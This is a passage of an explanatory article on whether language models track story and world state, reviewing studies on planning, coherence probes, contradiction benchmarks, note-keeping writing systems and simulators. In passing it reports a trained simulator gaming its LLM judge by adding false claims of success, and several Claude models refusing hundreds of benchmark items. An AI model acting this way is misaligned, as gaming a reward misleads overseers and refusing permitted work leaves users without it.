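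The same models did plan over very short distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The 14-billion-weight model usually got this right, and suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. Hanna and Ameisen also tested similar features in simple children's stories. Pushing a model towards "night" or "dream" could make it write a phrase leading up to that word, such as "had a recurring dream". The larger models did this more often, but the features involved turned up in only a small minority of couplets.

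The way base models are trained may explain why backward planning is rare. A base model trains only on existing text, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. If it predicts "a" before "accountant", the text still supplies "an", and the next prediction starts from there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training a model on its own output could encourage more planning. The models they tested are small by current standards, and planning increased with size, so newer models may well plan further ahead.

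### Why regenerated stories still differ

A model that plans can still give different answers when someone regenerates its reply. Every run from the same prompt starts with the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. So if a key in the story opens a clock in one run and a diary in another, the activations at the end of the prompt can't have contained the outcome of each run. They can contain only tendencies towards several outcomes. For example, the 500 OLMo stories studied by Jung and colleagues all began from the same four-word request, but each had anywhere from 4 to 17 main events.

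Claude's couplet fits this description, because the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break. Each was a candidate that could shape the line. Sampling then adds words that favour one candidate over another, and the model computes new activations from those words. Suppose the next sentence in Mara's story will be either y₁, in which Oswin hears ticking in the hall, or y₂, in which he notices a small locked book. The probability of the clock case is then

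P(clock | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(clock | c, y₁) + P(y₂ | c) × P(clock | c, y₂).

As a made-up example, suppose y₁ has a probability of 0.6 and leads to the clock 95% of the time, while y₂ has a probability of 0.4 and leads to it 10% of the time. The clock's total probability is then 0.61. A probe would be right to predict a clock before the sentence is written, and the model might have produced the ticking because it already represented a clock. But the clock isn't settled, because one unlikely draw can replace it with a diary. An early tendency can also be lost without any random draws, as happened in twenty questions when further questions changed the model's choice.

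An event could still become settled partway through a story, before the text reveals it. In Mara's story, all the continuations would begin to agree that the key opens the clock case before anything in the text pointed to a clock. The experiments on rhymes come closest to testing this, but they cover only a single line of verse, and the experiments on stories predict kinds of events rather than specific ones. For now, an outline or a saved note is a more dependable way to settle what the key opens.

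## What coherence shows, and what it does not

Suppose a language model writes 9,000 words about Mara and Oswin, and the key is never in two places at once. It is tempting to conclude that the model kept track of where the key was. The argument has four steps:

1. A long story gives its writer many chances to contradict an earlier fact.
2. A writer who isn't keeping track of the facts will contradict some of them.
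3. The model's story contains no contradictions.
4. So the model was keeping track of the facts.

A coherent story supports at most the tracking claim. It contains no evidence about facts it never mentions, so it can't show that the model maintains a complete world.

### Coherence without tracking, and tracking without coherence

The argument depends on its second step. Let C be the observation that the story is coherent and T the hypothesis that the model tracks the situation. By Bayes' rule,

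P(T | C) / P(not T | C) = [P(C | T) / P(C | not T)] × [P(T) / P(not T)].

The first factor on the right measures how much the coherent story should change our minds. As a made-up example, suppose a model that tracks the situation would write a coherent story 95% of the time, and one that doesn't would do so 80% of the time. The factor is then about 1.2, so the story is very weak evidence that the model tracks the situation. If the second figure were 5%, the factor would be 19.

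A model that doesn't track the story's world could probably still write fairly coherent stories, because the text already contains many of the facts. If the first page describes the key as brass, attention can copy "brass" whenever the key comes up again. The model also generates the story itself, so it can leave out objects it has lost track of. In the tests with numbered boxes, researchers could ask about any box, but a story need never mention the tin again. Many correct details are also likely ones. Characters often take keys out of their pockets, so a model that had lost track of this key might still write that Oswin took it from his pocket.

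These explanations work less well for implied facts, such as where the key is after Oswin carries it upstairs inside the tin, because the model has no sentence to copy them from. Getting such facts right when the plot depends on them is better evidence of tracking than calling the key brass 50 times.

A contradiction also doesn't show that the model failed to track the facts of the story. A model can represent a fact correctly and still contradict it, because sampling sometimes picks an unlikely word. As with Greenblatt's marker, small probabilities add up over a long text. If a story has 500 places where a contradiction is possible, and the model gives it a probability of 0.001 at each, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so about four in ten such stories would contain a contradiction. The activations may also contain a fact that doesn't affect the predictions that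 should depend on it, as in the small networks that represented the depth of nested brackets.

### A vegetarian orders a cheeseburger

de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, compared what models' activations contain about a contradiction with what the models report when asked. They used 25 pairs of short stories. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries. An earlier passage describes her either as a strict vegetarian of ten years' standing or as someone who never worries about her diet. The rest of the text is the same in both versions, including the sentence with the order.

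Psychologists wrote 18 of the pairs for studies of human readers, and the researchers wrote the other seven with help from Claude. The models read the stories rather than wrote them, so the experiment tests whether a model registers a contradiction in a story it reads, which is only part of what it takes to avoid writing one.

The researchers first measured the *perplexity* of the sentence with the order. For a sentence of n tokens this is

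PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | everything before it)),

so a higher value means that the model found the sentence less likely. On average, all six models found it less likely in the incoherent version. This alone is weak evidence of tracking, because the word "vegetarian" could make "cheeseburger" less likely by simple association, whoever the vegetarian was.

They then trained linear probes to tell coherent from incoherent stories, using the activations at the last token of the critical sentence. They kept both versions of each story together in either the training set or the test set. They also asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variants of the prompt. The table gives the probes' accuracy (chance is 0.50) and the average ratings. The last two columns give the difference between the ratings, first as calculated by subtraction and then as printed in the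 paper.

| Model | Probe at critical sentence | Probe at end of story | Rating, coherent | Rating, incoherent | Difference | Printed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.67 | 6.26 | 6.03 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 6.47 | 4.61 | 1.86 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.68 | 6.63 | 6.61 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.96 | 0.82 | 6.21 | 5.53 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
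| Qwen3 8B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 6.17 | 5.00 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.85 | 0.60 | 6.17 | 5.97 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The printed differences don't match the ratings. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper prints no difference, though the ratings differ by 0.23. These errors don't affect the main result. With either set of figures, four of the six models rate the two kinds of story less than a point apart. Even Llama 3.1 70B gave the incoherent stories an average rating above 4, the middle of the scale. Asking the models a true-or-false question about whether each story was coherent didn't help.

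The activations at the critical sentence therefore contain information that the ratings barely reflect. Because the probes do worse at the end of the story, de Langis and colleagues suggest that models may lose this information by then. They also note that it may remain at the earlier token, where attention can still retrieve it. The second explanation fits CodeLlama, which seems to compute a box's contents only when the next word depends on them.

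Comparing the models doesn't settle the matter. The two largest have the same probe score at the end of the story, but one separates the stories by 1.86 points and the other by 0.68. Qwen3 8B separates them by 1.17 points with a much lower probe score. It writes out its reasoning before answering, which may help it go back to the contradiction, but R1-Distill-Llama 8B also writes out its reasoning and barely separates the stories. The reasoning also produced false alarms. In one story, Qwen3 8B's reasoning flagged a man's extra workouts before and after his walks as odd.

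Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 were released in 2024, and the two reasoning models in 2025. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the poor ratings are weak evidence of what current models would detect.

### Contradictions and surprises

A probe that separates these stories may only be detecting surprise. A vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger is surprising, but a story can explain it. One test used a version in which Joan, another character, overhears people at a party discussing a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumes that they mean Mary. Mary's cheeseburger order is then consistent with everything in the story.

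Probes were poor at distinguishing these explained stories from the incoherent ones. Even at the best layer, accuracy ranged from 41% to 64% across the six models, compared with 80% to 92% for the original pairs. The researchers suggest that the models may represent something like unexpectedness instead of incoherence.

Their other figures make this less clear. Probes separated the explained stories from the coherent ones with only 43% to 54% accuracy. If the probes detected only surprise, this should have been easy, because the explained stories would look like the incoherent ones. Perhaps the explanation moves the activations part of the way back towards those for a coherent story, or perhaps there were too few stories to train a probe to detect a subtle difference.

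de Langis and colleagues also sorted the contradictions into two kinds. In 15 of the pairs, a character acts against an established trait, as Mary does. In the other ten, an event doesn't fit the setting, such as rain in the desert or faded jeans at a formal restaurant. Probes were generally more accurate on the setting stories, and perplexity rose more. The researchers propose that models rely on general knowledge of deserts and restaurants more than on what a story has established about Mary.

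The perplexity result depends on whether one measures the rise as a difference or a ratio. For Llama 3.1 70B, on the 18 original pairs, perplexity went from 16.0 to 31.3 in the setting stories and from 6.3 to 11.7 in the character stories. The difference is nearly three times as large in the setting stories, but perplexity roughly doubled in both. Ratios are the fairer comparison, since perplexity is an exponential and the setting sentences were harder to predict even without a contradiction. Measured as a ratio, the rise is larger for settings in only four of the six models.

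The comparison with people is weaker still. Human readers spent about as long on the critical sentences in the setting stories (1,968 milliseconds) as in the character stories (1,914 milliseconds). But these averages combine coherent and incoherent versions, so they don't show how much each kind of contradiction slowed people down. The researchers say they had too little data to test that.

### Counting contradictions in long stories

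Stories that models write themselves test the argument from coherence more directly. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts, most of which ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a plot, while others give an opening, an outline, or both a beginning and an ending.

The benchmark covers 19 types of error in five groups:

- *timeline and plot*, such as conflicting dates or effects without causes;
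- *characterisation*, such as a character forgetting someone she has met;
- *world-building*, such as magic that breaks its own rules;
- *factual detail*, such as eyes that change colour or a captain whose surname changes;
- *style*, such as a sudden switch from "I" to "she".

Not all of these errors are contradictions. An abandoned plot thread, for example, counts as an error, but a story that never reveals what the key opens may still be consistent.

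A language model, o4-mini, looks for the errors. It extracts suspicious passages, compares them in pairs, and quotes both sides of each contradiction it reports. If it reports e errors in a story of w words, the story's score is

CED = e / (w / 10,000),

where CED stands for consistency error density. The table gives averages for some of the models.

| Model | Average words per story | Errors per 10,000 words | Errors per story |
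|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.113 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.305 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.520 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 4,949 | 0.528 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.541 | 0.15 |
| Grok 4 | 2,765 | 0.670 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.711 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 | 3,227 | 1.300 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 3.447 | 0.38 |

On these figures, GPT-5 made fewer than one detected error in every ten stories, though its stories were among the longest. GPT-4o also had only 0.09 errors per story, but its stories were about an eighth of the requested length, which left few chances for error. Most of the models tested date from 2025, and none is a current leading model.

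The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to story length. This is slightly surprising, because if every new fact were equally likely to clash with every earlier one, errors would grow with the square of the length. Perhaps most new facts bear on only a few old ones, or perhaps the checker misses more errors in longer stories.

Most of the errors were in factual details and the timeline. More than half of GPT-5's errors were in factual details. The paper reports that contradictions tend to appear around the middle of a story. For six of the seven error types with published averages, the original fact appears on average 20% to 24% of the way through the story and the contradiction 34% to 49%. An average near the middle doesn't show that errors cluster there, because errors spread over the whole story could produce the same average.

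For contradictions about geography, the average gap between the earlier fact and the contradiction was 31% of the story, or about 2,800 words in a story of 9,000. That is well within the context of any of these models, so attention could still retrieve the fact. Having the facts in the text makes coherence easier but doesn't guarantee it. Switches of perspective had an average gap of under 5%, so they are probably local slips.

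Li, Guo and colleagues also measured how uncertain two Qwen3 models were while writing the erroneous passages, using the entropy of their next-token probabilities. Average entropy was 19% higher in the errors than in the whole text for the smaller model and 12% higher for the larger one. They conclude that the models do not err unknowingly. This conclusion is too strong, because names, dates and measurements may be harder to predict than other words even when they are right. It would be better to compare the errors with correct details of the same kind.

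### When a language model is the judge

All these scores depend on a language model reading the stories correctly. Li, Guo and colleagues tested their checker on 200 stories in which another model had planted 1,000 errors. It found 550 of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found only 14% of the errors on average according to the paper's table, or 17% according to its text. If the checker also misses 45% of the errors that models make by accident, the real error rates are higher than the scores suggest. But planted errors may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

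Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, found further problems with the benchmark when they extended it to novels of 100,000 words. The benchmark's released code counts each type of error once per story, so three wrong names and one wrong date count as two errors. Wan and Chen therefore also reported the number of individual contradictions.

Wan and Chen also found that a judge can't list every error in a very long text. In complete stories by an early version of their system, the judge reported an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000, so the number of errors per word appeared to fall by about half. They switched to counting only errors that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, while still giving the judge the entire story to check them against.

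They tested whether their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, could remember that much by inserting 120 pairs of contradictory statements into stories of different lengths. The judge detected all 120 contradictions, even when the two statements were about 101,000 words apart. These contradictions were obvious, so the test doesn't show how many subtle ones the judge would miss.

In the same test, the judge wrongly flagged six of 24 consistent inserted pairs as the type of contradiction under test. It flagged 79% of the 24 as an error of some type, mostly a shift in style caused by the insertion. It flagged each real contradiction under about four types on average, so the count of individual errors includes many duplicates.

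Small changes in the judge's instructions also affect the scores. For 20 stories of 10,000 words, Wan and Chen ran the judge with and without a marker showing that every chapter was in scope. With the marker, the judge made nearly three times as many reports and found about 91% of the confirmed errors, up from about 38%. The scores are therefore useful for comparing writers under the same judge and instructions, but are poor absolute measures of coherence.

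### Systems that write the state down

Some researchers try to prevent contradictions by having a program keep a written record of the story. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this scene by scene. It keeps one record of things that should never change, such as the rules of the world and the characters' fixed traits. A second record holds the events so far, the current state of people and objects, and any unresolved plot points.

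Before each scene, the system lists what must be true at the start, what must be true afterwards, and what must not happen. If Oswin opens the clock case in the scene, the conditions might be that he has the key, the case ends up open, and the key doesn't turn up in the tin. The language model writes a draft, and the system checks it against these conditions. If the draft violates any of them, the model rewrites the offending sentences. The system updates the record only after the scene passes.

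The researchers tested ConWriter on 20 ConStory-Bench prompts, with o4-mini as the judge. The table compares ConWriter with the same models writing the whole story directly. Scores are errors per 10,000 words, and the lengths are minimums.

| Model | Direct, 3,000 words | ConWriter | Direct, 6,000 words | ConWriter | Direct, 12,000 words | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.166 | 0.035 | 0.411 | 0.073 | 0.330 | 0.163 |
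| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.066 | 0.134 | 0.642 | 0.297 | 0.660 | 0.326 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.253 | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.032 |

The paper's percentages make some of these gains sound larger than they are. At 3,000 words, ConWriter cuts Qwen3.5-Plus's score by 79%, but with 20 stories, the scores are consistent with one error without ConWriter and one with it, the second in a much longer story. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash at the same length is more convincing, because the scores imply a fall from about ten errors to one.

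Removing the changing record raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score at 3,000 words from 0.134 to 0.750. Removing the structured checks raised it almost as much, to 0.684. The stories in these trials were about twice as long as those from the full system, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from checking and rewriting, not just from keeping a record.

With GPT-5.4-nano, ConWriter used about 13 times as many tokens as direct writing on the five stories for which token use was measured. It was also unreliable with GPT-5 on the longer stories. After repeated corrections, GPT-5 sometimes left the errors in place or fixed them but missed the required length.

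Wan and Chen built NSTAgent, a system that writes whole novels one chapter at a time from a fixed outline. After each chapter, the language model updates a record of each character's current location, goals, knowledge and possessions; past events; and promises the story has not yet fulfilled. In Mara's story, the entry for Oswin would include the brass key, and the list of promises might include revealing what it opens. The list can include that promise without saying what the key opens, although the outline may already contain an answer.

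The model can also search or reread earlier chapters. At 100,000 words, the record held about a dozen characters, fewer than ten unkept promises and 120 to 160 past events. A novel of that length cost about $1.32 to write with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The main comparison was with a rolling summary, which the model rewrites after every chapter. The table gives individual contradictions per 10,000 words. Each length up to 50,000 words had 100 prompts, and the longest had 50.

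| Model | Method | 10,000 words | 20,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Rolling summary | 9.17 | 10.92 | 11.46 | 11.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | NSTAgent | 6.39 | 8.35 | 8.91 | 7.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Rolling summary | 6.65 | 8.97 | 9.10 | 9.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | NSTAgent | 6.83 | 7.70 | 7.70 | 7.22 |

NSTAgent did better in every case except GPT-5.6 Luna at 10,000 words, where the difference was not significant. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 100,000 words, name confusions fell from 0.75 to 0.19 per 10,000 words, and characters misremembered their own past half as often. A model can easily lose or alter such details each time it rewrites a summary.

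Scores from the two papers can't be compared. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writing directly, scored 0.66 at 12,000 words in the ConWriter experiments and 6.2 at 10,000 words in Wan and Chen's experiments, even when Wan and Chen counted only types of error. The papers used different judges and prompts, and the difference in judges seems the most likely reason for the ninefold gap.

### Whether the gains show that something was missing

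Even if written notes make a model's stories more coherent, the experiments don't show that the model had no internal record of its own. One reason is that when NSTAgent's model starts a chapter, its context contains the prompt, the outline and the record, but none of the earlier chapters. With the rolling summary, the context also omits them. In both cases the notes replace text that the model would otherwise have to look up, so the comparison shows which kind of notes works better.

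The notes also have to come from somewhere. In NSTAgent, the same language model that writes the chapter writes the record, and it has to work out from the chapter where Oswin is and what he is carrying. A model that couldn't do this would fill the record with mistakes. The gains therefore suggest that the model can work out the state of the story when the task requires it, but doesn't reliably do so, or doesn't use the result, while it is writing prose. (Hangman is different, because there the notes held a secret word that the model couldn't have recovered from the conversation.)

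A written record can even make results worse. DOME, a 2025 system that stores a story's facts as a network of people, things and relations, raised Qwen3.5-Plus's score at 3,000 words from 0.166 to 0.855 in tests by Li, Yang and colleagues. In Wan and Chen's tests at 10,000 words, it produced more errors than direct writing with both models. Each system also changes the planning, the number of drafts and the input the model receives, and any of these could affect the score, so these results aren't good evidence that the models had a good internal record which DOME spoiled.

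In the closest thing to a fair test, Wan and Chen removed only the record from NSTAgent and still let the model search and reread. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 20,000 words, contradictions rose by about an eighth, from 8.35 to 9.40 per 10,000 words. The model also looked back at earlier chapters 53 times per story instead of 31, so it partly made up for the missing record by rereading. Removing the tools for rereading and correcting chapters, while keeping the record, raised contradictions slightly more, to 9.79.

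A more direct approach would be to examine a model's activations just before it writes a contradiction. Suppose the tin was blue on the first page and the model is about to call it green. If a probe finds "blue" in the activations, and strengthening that representation makes the model write "blue", then the model represented the fact but gave it too little weight. If the probe finds nothing there, the fact may still be available at an earlier token, and the researcher would have to check whether attention retrieves it. The contradiction would be good evidence that the model had lost track of the tin only if both searches failed.

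## How well language models run a world that someone else has specified

A language model that loses track of the tin while writing about Mara can stop mentioning it, and readers may never notice. It can't do that when someone else has specified the world. Suppose a programmer turns the story into a small game in which the tin, the key and Oswin's pocket are objects with definite properties. The program computes the result of each action, and the model has to predict that result, including what has happened to objects the player has ignored for an hour.

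This is the strictest of the tests that use only a model's output, because researchers know the rules and can compare every prediction with the true result. It also comes closest to testing the claim that language models can run a world, though only for facts that the programmer, rather than the model, has decided, such as what a key opens.

### Predicting the next state

The usual form of the test is *next-state prediction*. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, define it as a function:

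F(c, sₜ, aₜ) = (sₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁, dₜ₊₁).

The model receives a description of the game and its rules, the complete current state and the player's action. It must predict the next state, the player's score and whether the game is over.

In one example, a cup is in a sink and the player turns on the tap. This simplified version shows the two stages of the change separately.

| Object | Before | After the player's action | After the world's own changes |
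|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | off | on | on |
| Cup in the sink | empty | empty | full of water |
| Stove | off | off | off |

If a player turns on the tap over a cup, the running water fills the cup without further action from the player. A simulator can fail by leaving the cup empty or by changing something unrelated, such as turning on the stove.

Wang and colleagues collected 76,369 such transitions from 31 text games and tested GPT-4 on a sample of 2,954. When something in the state should have changed, GPT-4 got the whole result right at most 59.9% of the time. In the same setting, it was right only 63.5% of the time when nothing should have changed. It did better on the direct effects of actions (up to 77.1%) than on changes that happened without anyone acting (up to 49.7%).

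Four people averaged 80% on transitions where GPT-4 scored about 50%. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the transitions came from the five games on which GPT-4 had done worst, and the four people had helped write the paper.

Models much newer than GPT-4 show a similar weakness. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 transitions from software, business tools, games, mathematics and dialogue. The models had to work out the current state from a history of actions and responses. GPT-6 Astra came first with 49.57%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.13%. On average, the 20 models succeeded 43.49% of the time when the action changed nothing and 5.10% of the time when it changed something that the action didn't name.

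Nearly all the items with such indirect effects also had long histories, so the length of the histories may have lowered the score as much as the effects did. The ranking is also unreliable for four Claude models. They refused hundreds of items, mostly because of safeguards against misuse in hacking, and Saban and colleagues counted these refusals as failures.

### How errors build up

A model predicting a single transition starts from a correct history, but in a long run it has to continue from its own predictions. Wang and colleagues estimate that a simulator with 59.9% accuracy would have about a 0.6% chance (0.599¹⁰) of getting ten steps right. The estimate is rough because it treats the steps as independent and assumes that every step involves a change.

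How fast errors grow depends on what they affect. *Textual Belief States for World Models*, a 2026 paper on simulators that carry a written state from step to step, gives an upper bound. If eₘ is the error in the state after m steps, *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) has

eₘ₊₁ ≤ L eₘ + η,

where η is the most new error that one step can add and L is the most by which a step can multiply the existing error. If L is 0.5 and η is 0.1, the bound settles at 0.2 however long the run lasts. If L is above 1, it grows exponentially. A mistake about the tin's colour may never cause another, whereas a mistake about who has the key can affect every scene with a lock in it.

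The paper contrasts this with a model that predicts from the full record of its earlier predictions. Every old mistake then stays in the input, and the bound on the error grows with each step. A model writing a story is in much the same position. These bounds describe the worst case, so a particular run may do much better.

*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of losing correct feedback. Four models read the code of a small software service (such as a bank ledger), a record of the requests it had handled, and a description of one change to the code or stored data. They then predicted the service's responses to 40 further requests. The table shows their accuracy on the responses that the change affected. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple rule that repeats the latest visible response to the same request.

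| What the model saw of the earlier further requests | Four models | Repeating the latest response |
|---|---|---|
| The requests and their correct responses | 54.3–61.7% | 19.3% |
| Nothing | 23.2–29.0% | 3.3% |
| The requests and the model's own predictions | 24.8–33.2% | 2.2% |

When the models worked from their own predictions, they got all 40 responses right in at most 1.2% of the 255 scenarios. Their own record of the run helped surprisingly little, since their results were similarly poor when they couldn't see the intervening requests. Being given correct responses helped a great deal, but part of the gain had nothing to do with simulation, because the repeating rule benefited too.

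### Models trained as simulators

The models in these tests worked from instructions alone. A model may do much better after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples of the task. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the gap between instructed and fine-tuned simulators one of its most consistent findings.

*From Word to World* (2025) shows how large the gap can be. Li, Wang and colleagues tested models on a household game (ALFWorld), a school science game (SciWorld), an adventure game (TextWorld), a shopping website (WebShop) and a collection of software tools (StableToolBench). They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on tens of thousands of recorded runs. The table gives the percentage of next states that each model predicted exactly.

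| Model | Household | Science | Adventure | Shopping | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 | 48.9 |

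An exact match requires the right wording as well as the right facts, so part of the improvement probably comes from learning how each environment phrases things. GPT-5's rise from 13.1% to 49.4% after three examples supports this, since a model can't learn much about how a science game works from so few.

The fine-tuned model also had more information in some environments than in others. It received a full description of the starting state in the household and science games but not in the adventure game, so there it could not know what was in an unopened drawer.

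To test longer runs, Li, Wang and colleagues had another model act inside the simulated world, then replayed its actions in the real environment. They calculated

consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate of the same model acting in the real environment.

With the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as the simulator, this ratio averaged 0.96 in the household game, 0.91 in the science game and 0.92 in the adventure game, but only 0.67 on the shopping site, where the simulator had to invent search results. When GPT-4o's shopping runs started from real search results, its ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

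A simulator can get some details wrong and still have a high ratio, because a plan can succeed despite mistakes about things it doesn't involve. The simulator can also let a plan succeed when it would fail in the real environment. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in all its simulated adventure games, but only 69% of those runs succeeded when replayed in the real one.

The ratio also depended on what the training runs covered. Most came from GPT-4o, which usually acts sensibly. Weaker models act more strangely, which led to situations that were rare in the simulator's training data. In the science game, a simulator trained on 4,000 GPT-4o runs had a ratio of 0.49 when GPT-4o-mini was the player. Replacing those runs with 1,000 from each of four models raised the ratio to 0.81, even though GPT-4o-mini wasn't one of the four. Similarly, the Othello and taxi networks learned more about their worlds from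 aimless moves than from expert ones.

In the simpler games, the fine-tuned models did more than memorise places. In the household game, for example, success rates in the simulation stayed close to those in the real game even when the layouts and kinds of room were new. Accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 training runs in the three games but was still rising at 160,000 on the software tools.

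The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained simulators on a larger scale, using more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven kinds of computer environment. The models first learned to predict what the environments returned, then practised reasoning about the next state before answering. Finally, they were rewarded for predictions that resembled the real result. A language model acting as judge gave most of the reward, and one simulator learned to exploit this by adding claims such as that the operation had succeeded with every field correctly filled in. The researchers countered this partly by having programs check some of the predictions.

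On the team's own benchmark, which scores predictions out of 100, training raised the larger model's score from 54.74 to 58.71 and the smaller one's from 47.73 to 56.39. The larger model thus scored slightly above GPT-5.4, which got 58.25 without such training. On *GlobeBench*, which gives no credit for partly correct answers, the trained smaller model ranked 15th of 20 with 14.46%.

The Qwen Team also had a simulator run invented worlds. In one, set in 2030, 430 people have moved to Mars, and the simulator produces news articles and population records to match. The team built 1,000 such worlds, each around a database of 300 to 500 rows of made-up facts. A search program trained in these worlds improved from 34.0 to 50.3 out of 100 on a test of real web searching. The improvement shows that the worlds were good enough to practise in, but it doesn't measure how consistent they were. The team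 also found that simulations got worse when the starting state wasn't detailed enough.

### Keeping a world running

In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can keep a world in order over many events. They gave eight models two jobs, which they call maintenance and deduction.

In maintenance, the model receives a story in instalments and has to make each event happen in an explicit world that a program stores, by submitting operations such as moving an object or changing a property. In one scene, a courier brings a card to a gate and a guard opens the gate with it. The model has to make the courier hand the card to the guard, which the story only implies, even if the gate would end up open without that step.

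Each of the 31 stories comes in three versions. The easy version gives the model the objects and the operations they allow. In the hard version the model must create the operations, and in the extreme version it receives only a map and must create the objects too. *Completion* is the share of required events, structures and prohibitions that the model gets right. *Relations* is the share of required links between events that hold, such as one causing another or two happening at once.

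In deduction, the model predicts how a world will change under fixed rules. The six worlds include a leaking space station and a town on the eve of an outbreak. Sometimes the model predicts the whole run without learning what really happened. In other runs it controls one character and sees the true result after each action. The rules it receives may be detailed or brief. A program compares the predicted changes with the true ones and calculates

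F1 = 2 × correct predictions / (predicted changes + actual changes).

If a model predicts four changes and gets three exactly right, and five changes actually occur, it scores 6/9, or 0.67. All the scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Completion | Relations | Detailed rules, no feedback | Brief rules, no feedback | Detailed rules, feedback | Brief rules, feedback | 48 time units ahead |
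|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.813 | 0.738 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.169 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.752 | 0.574 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 0.744 | 0.580 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.159 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 0.735 | 0.627 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.145 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.734 | 0.543 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.156 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.709 | 0.546 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.148 |
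| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.704 | 0.512 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.225 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.692 | 0.516 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.087 |

Every model completed events more reliably than it organised them. The average pass rate on causal links fell from 0.683 in the easy version to 0.356 in the extreme one, where every model scored lowest on them. Scores also declined from one instalment to the next. Changing the software around DeepSeek v4.1 Flash barely affected its maintenance scores, so the software probably isn't the main problem.

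The causal score falls partly because a causal link passes only if the cause and the effect both occur and the cause finishes before the effect begins. If a model completed 75% of events and its failures were independent, both events would occur only 56% of the time, so many links would fail even if the model always put events in the right order. The low score shows that the required chain of events often broke, but not that the models misunderstood what causes what.

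The models' deduction scores depended on detailed rules and feedback. Without feedback, the average score fell from 0.68 at the start of a run to 0.44 at the end with detailed rules, and from 0.27 to 0.04 with brief rules. With brief rules and feedback after each action, it fell only from 0.43 to 0.39. In those runs, though, the program supplied the correct state each time, so the model didn't have to keep track of it.

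Even with feedback, no model scored above 0.225 when it had to predict 48 time units ahead. Chen and colleagues conclude that models lack reliable foresight at that distance. Distance alone can't explain the low scores, though, because the predictions without feedback also covered 48 units at a time, and with detailed rules their scores began at 0.68. The forecasts in the last column also had to include the effects of a planned series of actions, and their scores combine runs with detailed and brief rules.

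The benchmark is small, particularly the deduction part, and a language model judges whether the maintenance events occurred. Only three models attempted all the cases. The other five ran a subset that included nine of the 31 stories. Chen and colleagues chose those nine partly because they distinguished well between the first three models. For Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3, the deduction scores come from a single round of runs. The eight models don't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model.

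### What trained simulators show about storytelling

The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B shows that a language model can keep a small world consistent over many actions, even though it predicts one token at a time. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may have created an ability that the model didn't have when it was only continuing ordinary text.

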